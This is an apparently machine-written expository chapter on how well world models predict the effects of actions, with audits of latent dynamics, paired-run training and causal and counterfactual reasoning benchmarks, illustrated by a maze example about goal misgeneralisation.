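Latent pushes, causal edits and superpowers all depend on a world model to predict what follows a change. If a designer moves the cheese in an imagined maze and the model predicts the wrong consequences, the policy still learns from them. *Intervention fidelity* is how closely a model's predicted effects of actions match their actual effects in the environment. Ordinary training only teaches a model to predict recordings, and a model can do that well while being badly wrong about what an action changes.

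### A good forecast can ignore the action

Suppose that in one corridor the recorded mouse stepped left, towards the corner, 98 times out of 100, and right twice. A model that ignores the action and always predicts a step to the left is correct 98 per cent of the time. But it is wrong whenever the mouse steps right, and the actions of a policy trained in this model would have no effect on what happens in the corridor.

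Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the general problem. For an agent with a fixed set of moves, their formula becomes

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $P$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\pi$ is the policy that produced the recordings. A model trained on the recordings may learn $P_\pi$, which does not depend on $a$ and predicts what usually happens next when $\pi$ chooses the actions.

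Nam and colleagues' main example is Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. In expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues used a model trained on these recordings to plan for a task they call Avoid-T, where the agent just has to steer clear of the block. The task requires only simple movement, and every position and action in it is familiar from the recordings. But the recordings rarely show an agent moving away from the block when it is already far from it, and the model failed at the task.

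They built eight such variants from four standard tasks and found failures across several kinds of world model. Even models given the exact positions of objects instead of images predicted and planned worse on the variants, so the encoder isn't the only cause. If the cheese lay in the corner of every recorded maze, moving it would be a harder test than any of these, because its new position would be unfamiliar in itself, not just in combination with something else.

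A hidden influence on the recorded actions can also mislead a model, as the patients' ages did in the clinic example. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives two conditions for treating predictions from recordings as predictions about interventions: there is no such hidden influence, and the recordings cover the actions in question. In an example from *Counterfactual World Models* that breaks the first condition, a skipper feels the current and steers against it. If the skipper cancels the current exactly, the boat always goes straight, and a model that cannot detect the current will learn that the rudder does nothing, no matter how many recordings of this skipper it is trained on.

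### Auditing the effects of actions

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measures intervention fidelity directly, starting with a coarse test. The model predicts several steps ahead under a given sequence of actions, and a simple readout decodes physical quantities, such as speed, from the predicted latent state. The model's *operator error* is the difference between these decoded values and the values the same actions produce in the environment.

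Vakalis applied this test to five released sizes of TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans in a learned latent space. The task was Cheetah, in which a simulated body has to run. Models with higher operator error earned lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The two rankings were exact opposites except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The error in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five models. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the worst operator error and its return collapsed, so checking only the reward predictor would not have revealed the problem.

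The coarse test cannot distinguish a latent state that lacks the information from a transition rule that changes it wrongly. Vakalis therefore designed a finer audit with three gates:

1. **Capture.** Can the readout recover the quantity of interest from encodings of real situations?
2. **Real-effect resolvability.** When an action changes that quantity in the environment, can the readout detect the change from encodings of the real outcome?
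3. **Propagation.** Does the model's own prediction contain the same change?

The third gate's result is meaningful only if the model passes the other two gates. The audit compares the model with two baselines at this gate. One assumes that the action has no effect, and the other applies the readout to the real outcome, which shows the best the readout could do.

Three saved versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video to predict the encoding of the next image, passed the first two gates on Cheetah. Their predictions of how a pulse to one joint would change the torso's speed five steps later had an $R^2$ between −6.33 and −3.36. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and a negative one is worse than predicting no effect. The models' squared error was roughly four to seven times that of this baseline.

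The models predicted the action's overall effect on the latent state in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that encoded torso speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of similarity between latent states would not have revealed this error.

Other models did not fail this badly.

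| Task and model | $R^2$ of the readout on real effects | $R^2$ of the model's predicted effects | Models with the severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

PreJEPA, which uses features from a fixed image encoder, predicted almost none of the pulse's effect. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, two of the three models predicted part of the effect. All eleven models did worse than the readout applied to the real outcome.

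On the coarse test, LeWorldModel had less than half the operator error of a TD-MPC2 model trained with reward on the same task, but it failed the finer audit more severely than any other model family. The tests measure different things. Most of a running body's motion over five steps may be the same whichever joint receives a pulse, so a model can predict the motion fairly well and still be wrong about the pulse's effect.

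Vakalis notes several limits to these results. The finer audit covers two tasks, with one quantity each and a five-step horizon. The five sizes of TD-MPC2 came from one training recipe, so the correlation is a warning sign, not a rule for choosing models. Of 32 systems surveyed, only the PreJEPA family met all the original criteria for inclusion. The audit did not test whether wrongly predicted effects reduce a planner's reward, and it did not determine whether DreamerV3 predicts the effects of actions correctly.

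### High reward from a poor model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied how agents can succeed when their world models are this inaccurate in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (October 2026). They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

They call a latent world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Predicting a step in latent space must give the same result as taking the step in the environment and encoding what follows:

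$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

The latent state must also determine the full physical state, which rules out the constant encoder Zhu warns about. To measure how far a model departs from the first condition, they have it predict $H$ steps ahead without new observations, then calculate the $R^2$ between its predicted latent states and the encodings of the actual observations. They call this score latent rollout consistency.

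On the cart task, TD-MPC2 scored 83.4 per cent at 30 steps and earned a reward of 878 when it received the exact physical state. A version that received one image and the true velocities scored 79.5 per cent at 10 steps and only 5.0 per cent at 30, but it still earned a reward of 865.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested where the skill came from by removing TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planning with the frozen latent dynamics alone. Reward dropped sharply for the image-based models of the pendulum and the cart, so the other networks had evidently been compensating for the poor dynamics. They learned to do this in the training environment, and there is no reason to expect them to keep doing it after a designer moves the cheese or cuts a causal link.

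Part of the inaccuracy arises because a single image doesn't show velocity. Supplying the true velocities made rollouts more consistent for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, though not for DreamerV3, and did not close the gap with models that received the exact state. The rest seems to come from how images encode the state. When the researchers scrambled the state with a reversible function, which loses no information, LeWorldModel's predictions got worse and its reward fell as the scrambling became more complex.

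For one TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and consistency were uncorrelated across the tasks (−0.11). This doesn't contradict Vakalis's −0.90, which compares models of different sizes on a single task. Tasks differ in how far ahead an agent has to predict, and reaching with an arm requires predicting only one step ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that all latent world models fail this way. LeWorldModel's rollouts on the cart task were almost perfectly consistent when the model received the exact state.

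### Errors that look like confidence

One way to look for the errors is to check where the model is uncertain, usually by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. For PreJEPA, Vakalis found that disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well when the actions came from a trained policy (correlation 0.68) but hardly at all when they were random (0.03).

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested models with Dreamer's architecture by starting imagined rollouts from unfamiliar latent states in four movement tasks. The rollouts tended to drift towards regions of latent space that the training data covered well. As they drifted, the predictors' outputs converged, even though the predicted physical state remained far from the true one. When the agent usually earned high reward in the familiar region, the model also predicted too much reward.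 The evidence for the drift itself comes largely from plots of the rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

This kind of drift would be a serious problem for latent pushes. If a model has trained only on mazes with cheese at the top left, and a designer pushes the encoded cheese to the bottom right, the rollout could drift back towards that layout while the measured uncertainty falls.

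Other evidence suggests that changes have too little effect in learned models. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared the same robot policies in generated rollouts and reference runs. Changes to the scene often affected success less in the generated rollouts. It also found that models whose success rates tracked the reference runs more closely could still be wrong about which failures occurred, or when.

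### Training on pairs that differ in one action

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train a model on the effects of actions instead of hoping that it infers them from recordings.

1. Save the complete state of a simulator, including its random-number generator.
2. Run it forward with an action $a$ and encode the result as $z^{a}$.
3. Restore the saved state, run it forward with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, such as doing nothing, and encode the result as $z^{a_\varnothing}$.
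4. Train the model to predict the difference between the two results as well as the results themselves.

The added term is the *effect loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (\hat z^{a} - \hat z^{a_\varnothing}) - (z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}) \big\rVert^2$$

The two runs share everything except the action, so the action must have caused any difference between them. In the maze, the mouse might step into an empty corner in one run and stand still in the other. The cheese is in the same place in both, so the model learns that stepping into the corner does not move the cheese.

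Pairs contain more data than single recordings, so an improvement could come from the extra data alone. Resani and Shi therefore trained a control model on both runs of every pair as separate examples, without the effect loss. When they fine-tuned LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs in Push-T, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted latent effects by 28.4 per cent compared with the control.

That error is measured in each model's own latent space, so the physical error is more informative. The physical error did not improve on new pairs in which the action moved the block. When the researchers trained and tested on natural sequences of expert actions, the error in the block's predicted movement fell by 13.5 per cent. The benefit seems to depend on training with the kinds of actions that will matter later.

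The effect loss can make ordinary predictions worse. In CausalWorld, a simulated robot-manipulation benchmark, models trained from scratch with this loss were about 20 per cent better at predicting effects after a change in mass and friction, but their ordinary prediction errors were 51 to 53 per cent higher. Briefly fine-tuning a normally trained model with the effect loss avoided this increase. Ordinary error changed by between −4 and +2 per cent, and the error in predicted effects was still 13 per cent lower under the changed physics.

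Causal edits require a designer to know where an action enters the model and what it influences. In a synthetic system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, Resani and Shi also encouraged the model to let each action act on a single variable. The model assigned the action to an irrelevant variable in every test case. When they added a label for whichever variable responded first in the paired runs, the model assigned the action correctly in 99.95 per cent of cases.

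Even paired runs cannot always recover the links. If two events happen between observations, a chain in which A moves B and B moves C produces the same data as a system in which A moves both B and C directly. A designer who tries to cut the link from B to C may therefore be targeting a link that doesn't exist.

The method requires a simulator that can restore an exact state, because real trials never share the same state and chance factors. But a designer who has such a simulator, and can move the cheese in it, could train the policy there and skip the world model. Pairs are most useful when the simulator is too slow for that or covers only part of what the policy will encounter.

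### What recordings cannot determine

Even a world model that predicts the effects of interventions perfectly leaves some questions open. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that recordings alone cannot determine what would have happened in a particular event under a different action, no matter how many recordings there are or how large the model is.

Let $U$ be a chance factor that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Action $a$ always produces the outcome $Y(a) = U$. For another action, $a'$, there are two possible worlds:

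$$Y(a') = U \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y(a') = 1 - U$$

In both worlds, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. We see the result of only one action per event, so we can't tell the worlds apart from any number of recordings, even if we run experiments that choose the action at random. But if $a$ produced 0.9, $a'$ would also have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

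A model that generates outcomes from random noise $U$ has the same problem. It could infer the noise behind a recorded event and reuse it with another action $a'$, but replacing $U$ with $1 - U$ for $a'$ alone would reverse its counterfactuals without changing any of its ordinary predictions. Ruling this out requires an extra assumption that the recordings can't confirm, for example that the outcome rises with $U$ under every action.

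*Counterfactual World Models* gets its extra assumption from physics. If a hidden disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the action, the model can carry it over from the observed event:

$$\hat y(a') = y + \big[m(a') - m(a)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the observed outcome of the action taken, $a$, and $m$ gives the ordinary model's average prediction for each action in the same situation. The slippery Tuesday from earlier shows the arithmetic, with the cheese's distance in place of the action. The mouse needed 12 steps to reach cheese 9 squares away. With an average of one slip per run, a model predicts 10 steps for a distance of 9 and 6 steps for a distance of 5. The corrected answer is

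$$12 + 6 - 10 = 8$$

This is the same answer that abduction gave, without a separate step to infer the number of slips.

The assumption is often nearly true over short times. A current and a propeller push a boat separately, and they interact only because a different heading takes the boat to a place where the current is slightly different. The paper proves that the error left by the correction, as a share of the variation the disturbance causes, shrinks at least as fast as the square of the transition's duration. The correction needs several conditions to work:

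- The recorded actions cover the action in question, and depend only on what the model observes and on independent randomness.
- The disturbance adds its own force and does not scale the command.
- The transition is short and involves no impact or sudden contact.
- The encoded history is enough to determine how the system responds to the action.
- The effects add up in the chosen coordinates, as they usually do for positions but not for raw pixels.

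In four simulated environments, including a robot hand and a cup of liquid, ordinary models explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. The correction raised this to 86 to 96 per cent without retraining. A predictor that used the true simulator but not the observed outcome explained only about 50 per cent. A fifth environment, an underwater vehicle, needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90 to 94 per cent. These figures come from applying the correction to physical quantities decoded by a readout, which requires some labelled images.

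The correction fails at contacts. A small disturbance can determine whether a pusher touches a block, so the effect of changing the action depends heavily on the disturbance. For the block's velocity in Push-T, the correction did worse than ignoring the observed outcome, even when it used exact averages from the simulator.

It also fails when the disturbance scales the command. Suppose a motor normally moves an arm 10 cm forward on one command and 10 cm back on another, but today it is worn and delivers only 80 per cent. The forward command moves the arm 8 cm. The backward command would have moved it to −8 cm, but the correction gives

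$$8 + (-10) - 10 = -12$$

The ordinary prediction of −10 cm is off by 2 cm, and the corrected prediction is off by 4 cm. In the robot hand with this kind of fault, correcting the encoded outcome reduced the explained variation from about 41 per cent to between 6 and 11 per cent.

Ordinary imagined rollouts are enough to teach a mouse to seek cheese elsewhere, without counterfactuals of this kind. The path-specific objective of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt does require such counterfactuals, but its calculation can run over many steps, and the correction covers only one transition. Pushing someone into a river also involves physical contact.

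### How a policy comes to value the model's error

A policy trained in imagination learns to do whatever the model predicts will earn the most reward. Timor and colleagues proved that reward errors that average zero leave the expected update unchanged. However, a systematic error in a predicted effect can change which behaviour scores best.

Suppose every recorded maze has its cheese in the top-left corner. The mouse always finds cheese when it arrives there, so a model could learn that arriving in the corner makes cheese appear. A designer then places the cheese at the bottom right of an imagined maze, 200 steps from the mouse, while the top-left corner is only 20 steps away. The reward predictor correctly gives 1 only if the mouse and the cheese are on the same square. But in 70 per cent of rollouts, the latent dynamics move the cheese to the top-left corner as the mouse arrives there.

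| Route | Return predicted by the model | Return in the real maze |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps to the cheese | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 steps to the empty corner | 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.66 | 0 |

Training favours the corner, as it would at any error rate above about 58 per cent. The policy still learns to run there even though the designer has created a distinguishing situation and has the right reward, the two requirements for correcting a goal. Testing the model on more recordings would not reveal the mistake, because none of them contains an empty corner.

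In a real maze, this policy would look like one that values the corner. The model's error determines which place the policy seeks, whereas in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, the policy exploited errors in its learned world model but its goal was still to survive.

The example is invented, but researchers have observed the problems it combines. Berger and colleagues found that rollouts drifted towards familiar, highly rewarded states. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned world model, reports that errors accumulate over long rollouts and produce false signals of success, so training pushes the policy towards imaginary results. It therefore starts rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. That would not help the mouse, whose model is wrong at the decisive moment itself.

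Some world-model errors matter far more than others. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues identify the harmful ones by replaying a run and swapping the model's version of events in and out at chosen steps. In one test, a policy for the video game Pong scored 21 in its original simulator, which stood in for the world model, and 15 in a version where the screen went black at 15 moments. Two of the blackouts caused the entire loss, and the effect of one appeared more than 50 steps later. By testing blocks of steps and discarding those that made no difference, the method found both with at most 156 simulated runs, even for games of 3,000 steps. Li and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, so the method has yet to be shown to work on errors that a model has learned.

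In the mouse example, a designer could run Vakalis's audit before training the policy, using real mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The readout should recover the cheese's position from the encoded maze and show that the cheese stays put when the real mouse walks into the empty corner. The designer would then check whether the model also predicts that the cheese stays put. A few dozen mazes might be enough to expose the error, far fewer than would be needed to correct the policy by training on them directly.

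## What do causal reinforcement learning and counterfactual reasoning benchmarks show?

Vakalis's audit examines one world model at a time. To compare many systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Benchmarks about cause and effect contain four kinds of task:

- predicting an outcome, such as which objects will collide next
- answering a counterfactual question, such as which objects would have collided if one had been missing
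- choosing an informative intervention, such as which variable to change to find out what it affects
- acting well after the causal structure changes, such as when a familiar action starts to have a different effect

A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. All four measure what a system knows about consequences or how well it uses that knowledge, not which consequences it would choose.

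### Colliding objects

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) contains 20,000 computer-generated videos and more than 300,000 questions about them. In the videos, cubes, spheres and cylinders slide across a table and collide. Some questions ask what is in the video, which object or event was responsible for a collision, or what will happen after the video ends. The counterfactual questions ask which events would happen if one object were absent.

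A counterfactual question lists up to four possible events, and a system gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly, so random guessing scores about 10 per cent. In 2019 the best standard model scored 25.1 per cent on these questions, although it answered 86.4 per cent of the descriptive questions correctly. Yi and colleagues built a system with separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their motion and interpreting the question, and it scored 42.2 per cent on the counterfactual questions.

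Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, report more recent scores on 1,000 of the videos.

| System | Counterfactual questions fully correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% |
| PhysMind, which builds a simulation from the video | 70.6% |
| ATW, Zeng and colleagues' own system | 75.2% |

GPT-5.5 saw only eight still frames from each video, so its score may understate its ability, and newer models may do better.

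ATW uses Gemini 3 Flash to build and run a physics simulation. It adjusts the simulation until the simulated motion matches the video (abduction), removes the object named in the question (action), and runs the simulation again (prediction).

In tests on 100 videos, Gemini 3 Flash answered 9.7 per cent of the counterfactual questions correctly, no better than guessing, when it received precise positions and tracks for the objects but no simulation. With a simulation that it built and ran once, it answered 70.8 per cent correctly. When Zeng and colleagues replaced their method for fitting the simulation to the video with a random search of the same length, accuracy over all question types fell from 82.8 to 43.5 per cent.

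A simulation doesn't always help. On ContPhy, a benchmark that includes fluids and other continuous materials, GPT-5.5 answered 69.5 per cent of the counterfactual questions correctly, while ATW answered 63.0 per cent correctly.

### Hiding objects during training

Changing how a world model is trained can also make it better at counterfactual questions. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents C-JEPA, which hides whole objects from the model during training.

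A fixed encoder turns each video frame into a small set of vectors, roughly one per object. In ordinary training, the model sees every object's past and predicts its future, which it can often do by continuing the object's present motion. C-JEPA hides the past of some objects, except for the earliest frame, which identifies what is missing. The model has to fill in the hidden past as well as predict the future:

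$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{hidden past}} \lVert \hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau \rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{future}} \lVert \hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau \rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $z^i_\tau$ is the vector for object $i$ at time $\tau$, and the hat marks the model's prediction. Suppose a hidden red ball strikes a visible blue one. The blue ball's sudden change of direction is evidence of where the red ball was, so the model does better if it learns how objects affect each other.

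Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER by training a separate network to answer questions from C-JEPA's predicted continuation of each video. They tried two encoders. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly.

| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
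| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

Hiding four objects raised accuracy by 21 percentage points with the better encoder, but with the other encoder it made the model worse than hiding none. These videos show at most six objects at once, so hiding four can leave few clues about the hidden ones.

C-JEPA also helped with control. In the block-pushing task Push-T, hiding one object during training raised a planner's success rate from 76.0 to 88.7 per cent. A model that encoded each scene with about a hundred times as many numbers reached 91.3 per cent.

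Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues call hiding an object a "latent intervention", but they concede that it changes only what the model can see, not how the objects move. In a CLEVRER counterfactual, by contrast, the red ball is removed and the blue ball rolls straight on. Nam and colleagues also explain that "causal" in the method's name refers to predicting the future from the past, not to discovering true causes. One object may help the model fill in another only because the same unseen factor influences both.

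This concession is decisive for the mouse example. If a designer hides the cheese in mazes where it is always in the top-left corner, the model can learn to fill in cheese there, because it never sees a maze with cheese anywhere else.

### Learning to experiment

Systems that answer CLEVRER questions only watch videos. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent could learn to investigate causes for itself. Meta-reinforcement learning trains one network on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

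Each episode had a new causal system of five variables. Each variable was the sum of its causes, some with the sign reversed, plus a little noise. One variable was always hidden. The agent had four steps to gather information. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent chose a visible variable and received its value as reward. Random choices earned −1.25 on average.

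Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested the agents on 408 systems that were absent from training. Anything an agent knew about a new system therefore came from its four steps.

| Condition | What the agent did in the four steps | Where it had an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Chose a variable and saw a case in which it happened to equal 5 | Beat the best possible use of correlations when the variable set to −5 had causes of its own |
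| Interventional | Set a variable to 5 and saw what followed | Beat the observational agent when a hidden factor influenced both the variable set to −5 and others |
| Counterfactual | Set variables, then had to say which would have been highest in the last step under a different intervention | Beat the interventional agent when variables tied on average and only noise separated them |

Correlations can mislead an agent when, for example, variable A lowers variable B by A's value and only noise otherwise affects B. If B is −5 in passive records, we would estimate A at about 2.5, so A looks like a good choice. But if the environment has set B to −5, B's value gives no information about A, which is 0 on average. The observational agent learned this difference without intervening.

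The counterfactual condition required abduction. Suppose two variables both average 5, but in the last step noise raised one by 0.1 and lowered the other by 0.1. To pick the higher one, an agent must infer that noise and apply it to the changed case.

In every condition, agents that chose what to observe or change did better than agents whose choices were random. The interventional agent was only marginally better than the observational one overall, but it was clearly better in systems with a relevant hidden factor.

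These agents had a ready-made action for setting each variable. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, points out that an agent in a physical environment usually has to discover which sequence of movements changes one variable and leaves the rest alone. Lansdell used meta-learning to train agents for this harder case. Lampinen and colleagues' later agents again had ready-made interventions, but learned to use them from recordings of an expert.

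Goal misgeneralisation is unlikely in these experiments because the reward is always the value of the chosen variable, and no other feature reliably correlates with it.

### When the rules change

Alchemy is a video game in which the player experiments and acts on the results. Each episode has ten trials, and in each trial the player has three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's appearance and its worth, which ranges from −3 to 15 points. The player scores by dropping stones into a cauldron. The potions' effects stay the same within an episode but change between episodes, and there are 167,424 possible sets of rules. Some regularities hold in every episode, such as the green potion reversing the effect of the red one.

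*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) compared two strong reinforcement learning agents with an ideal observer, a program that tracks every set of rules consistent with what it has observed.

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Uses potions at random until a stone is worth 15 points | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |
| V-MPO agent | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

The V-MPO agent did no better in a version without graphics or movement, so these were not the source of its difficulty. An ideal observer could have worked out the rules by watching how the agent used potions, but the agent did not use this information. When Wang, King and colleagues trained an agent that received the current rules as an input, it scored close to the ideal observer in the simplified version. Agents trained to predict facts about the stones, potions and rules as well as to play also came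 close, without being told the rules during the test.

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024), Sawyer, Ke and colleagues tested language models on a text version of Alchemy. Gemini 2.5 did best, followed by Claude 3.7, while GPT-4o and o4-mini did worst. The models generally failed to improve from one trial to the next until the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations at regular intervals. The summaries also helped some models recover when the rules changed without warning in the middle of an episode.

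In a simpler task, the models had to find out which features of an object earned reward. When only one feature mattered, most chose near-optimal experiments. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that combining the results of experiments over time is harder than choosing the experiments. The findings are also dated, because newer models have replaced all of those tested.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses Alchemy to study only how an agent chooses experiments. The agent can test any stone with any potion, but one "evil" type of stone gives random results, so testing it reveals nothing about the rules.

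CausalWorld offers more direct control over what changes. In this benchmark, a simulated three-fingered robot arranges blocks into a target shape. *CausalWorld* (2020) lets researchers intervene on properties of the environment, such as the mass and friction changed in the Do-JEPA tests. According to *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the benchmark has twelve evaluation protocols and two ranges of values for its variables, so a researcher can train a policy in one range and test it in the other.

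Researchers have used CausalWorld for different purposes, so their scores are hard to compare. *Causal Counterfactuals* used it to test a training method based on counterfactuals, while *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) studied how interventions and the order of training tasks affect the transfer of skills. In both, the robot had to build a target shape, and success showed that it could still do so under new conditions.

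### Counterfactual questions for language models

A neural network can learn the three steps of counterfactual reasoning in a narrow setting. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers on sequences of number pairs that follow $y = \beta x + u$, where $u$ is noise. The network sees several pairs, then has to say what $y$ would have been in one of them if $x$ had been different:

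$$y^{\text{CF}} = y + \beta\,(x^{\text{CF}} - x)$$

The model must estimate $\beta$ from all the pairs and reuse the noise from the pair in question. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy. Versions without attention layers failed; these layers copy information from one part of a sequence to another. Training on more varied sequences helped.

Tests of general-purpose language models give a less consistent picture. CounterBench contains formally specified counterfactual questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports scores on 1,200 questions where guessing would be right half the time:

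| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without and with extra reasoning | 51.9%, 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with extra reasoning | 49.3%, 52.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B after training on 4,000 examples | 63.0% |
| Random forest, a simple statistical classifier | 79.1% |

The random forest's score casts doubt on the benchmark, because a simple classifier is unlikely to have worked through the causal systems and probably relied on statistical patterns in the answers. The language models' scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 scores well above chance on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, so a general inability to reason about counterfactuals probably doesn't explain its result here.

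A model can also score poorly by avoiding definite answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests whether models can judge counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on facts not given. GPT-5.2 scored 20 per cent on invalid claims, probably because it answered "conditional" 92 per cent of the time. The much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 per cent on the same claims. The test has only 100 items, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

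*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Half of a model's score is the proportion of causal links in its answer that the answer's text supports. The other half is based on a list of points a good answer should cover. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3. GPT-5.4 did all the marking, so the results may partly reflect its preferences. Wang, Du and colleagues also say that the causal-link measure does not fully test whether the links are true.

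I think CLEVRER gives the best evidence of the four, because a physics engine determines the right answers and a system has to judge every option correctly. But a model that predicts collisions well may still predict the effects of a new law poorly, and WhatIfBench can't yet show whether it does.

### Which gains from causal methods are well supported?

Causal reinforcement learning uses causal models to improve how policies learn or how researchers evaluate them. The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues includes tests of their own methods. The evidence is stronger for some uses than for others.

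The theoretical case is clearest for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would do from records of someone else's decisions. These estimates can be wrong when a hidden factor influenced both the decisions and their results, as patients' ages did in the clinic example, and collecting more records doesn't help. Bareinboim and colleagues set out graphical conditions under which the records are still enough to learn a good policy. In one of the survey's tests, a method that used measurable stand-ins to correct for the hidden factor earned 65 per cent more reward than it would have without the correction.

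*Credit assignment* means working out which actions deserve credit for a result. Suppose a mouse takes a 9-square route and slips three times, so it needs 12 steps. The route takes 10 steps on average, so ordinary learning treats the run as worse than expected. But an 11-square route would have taken 14 steps on the same day, so choosing the shorter one saved 2 steps. One method inferred a hidden factor affecting each run, then made comparisons of this kind. It did about as well as a method that could see the hidden factor directly. Buesing and colleagues' results on Sokoban also support this approach.

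Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart with features that predicted reward only during training. A method that ignored these features by design removed at least 99.8 per cent of the performance loss they caused. Armengol Urpí and colleagues' kitchen experiment is independent evidence that breaking a misleading correlation can improve robustness.

The survey's experiments use small environments that its authors built to contain the problems their methods address. The results show that the methods can work when those problems are present, but not how much they would help in a realistic task.

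The robustness result is the most relevant to goals because a policy that cannot detect the corner cannot learn to seek the corner itself. But someone has to identify the corner as the misleading feature, and the policy could still learn to move the mouse up and left.

### Testing prediction and choice together

A policy needs some ability to predict consequences in order to pursue them, but a high prediction score is not evidence of which consequences it pursues. In Zeng and colleagues' system, for example, access to a simulation raised Gemini 3 Flash's counterfactual score from 17 to 75 per cent without further training, so none of the gain came from a change in what the model had learned to value.

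Even a benchmark that requires action can leave it unclear what an agent values. In Alchemy, each stone has a marker whose brightness shows how many points the stone is worth. An agent that values points and one that values bright markers would make the same moves, so both could match the ideal observer's score.

A test of both prediction and value would measure them in the same situations. Each test maze would have the cheese and the corner in different places, about equally far away. Researchers would record whether the policy predicts that the corner holds no reward, then see where it goes. They could get the prediction from a world model, if the policy uses one, or from a readout of its internal state.

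Suppose three policies each run in 100 such mazes, and each goes to the corner whenever its prediction is wrong.

| Policy | Mazes with a correct prediction | Cheese chosen in those mazes | Cheese chosen in all 100 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| B | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 30 | 27 | 27 |

A prediction benchmark would rank A and B equally, although they pursue different goals. A choice test alone would suggest that B and C have both learned to value the corner. Together, the two measurements show that C, like A, chooses the cheese 90 per cent of the time when it has the correct location of the reward, so C needs a better model of the world, whereas B's goal has to change.

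This comparison could mislead if C predicts correctly only in easy mazes, where the cheese is also easier to reach. Researchers could check by giving C the missing information, as Wang, King and colleagues did when they supplied Alchemy's rules. If C then goes to the cheese in most of the other 70 mazes, its wrong predictions were causing it to miss the cheese. C would first have to learn to use such information, in training that doesn't also teach it to prefer the cheese.

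Moving the cheese further away a few steps at a time would also show how long the detour can get before the policy goes to the corner instead.

Finally, some test mazes should give the mouse an ability it never had in training, such as moving the cheese. Researchers would record what it expects the ability to do, whether it uses it, and where it goes afterwards. Running the whole benchmark before and after splicing, latent pushes or superpower training would show what each method changed.

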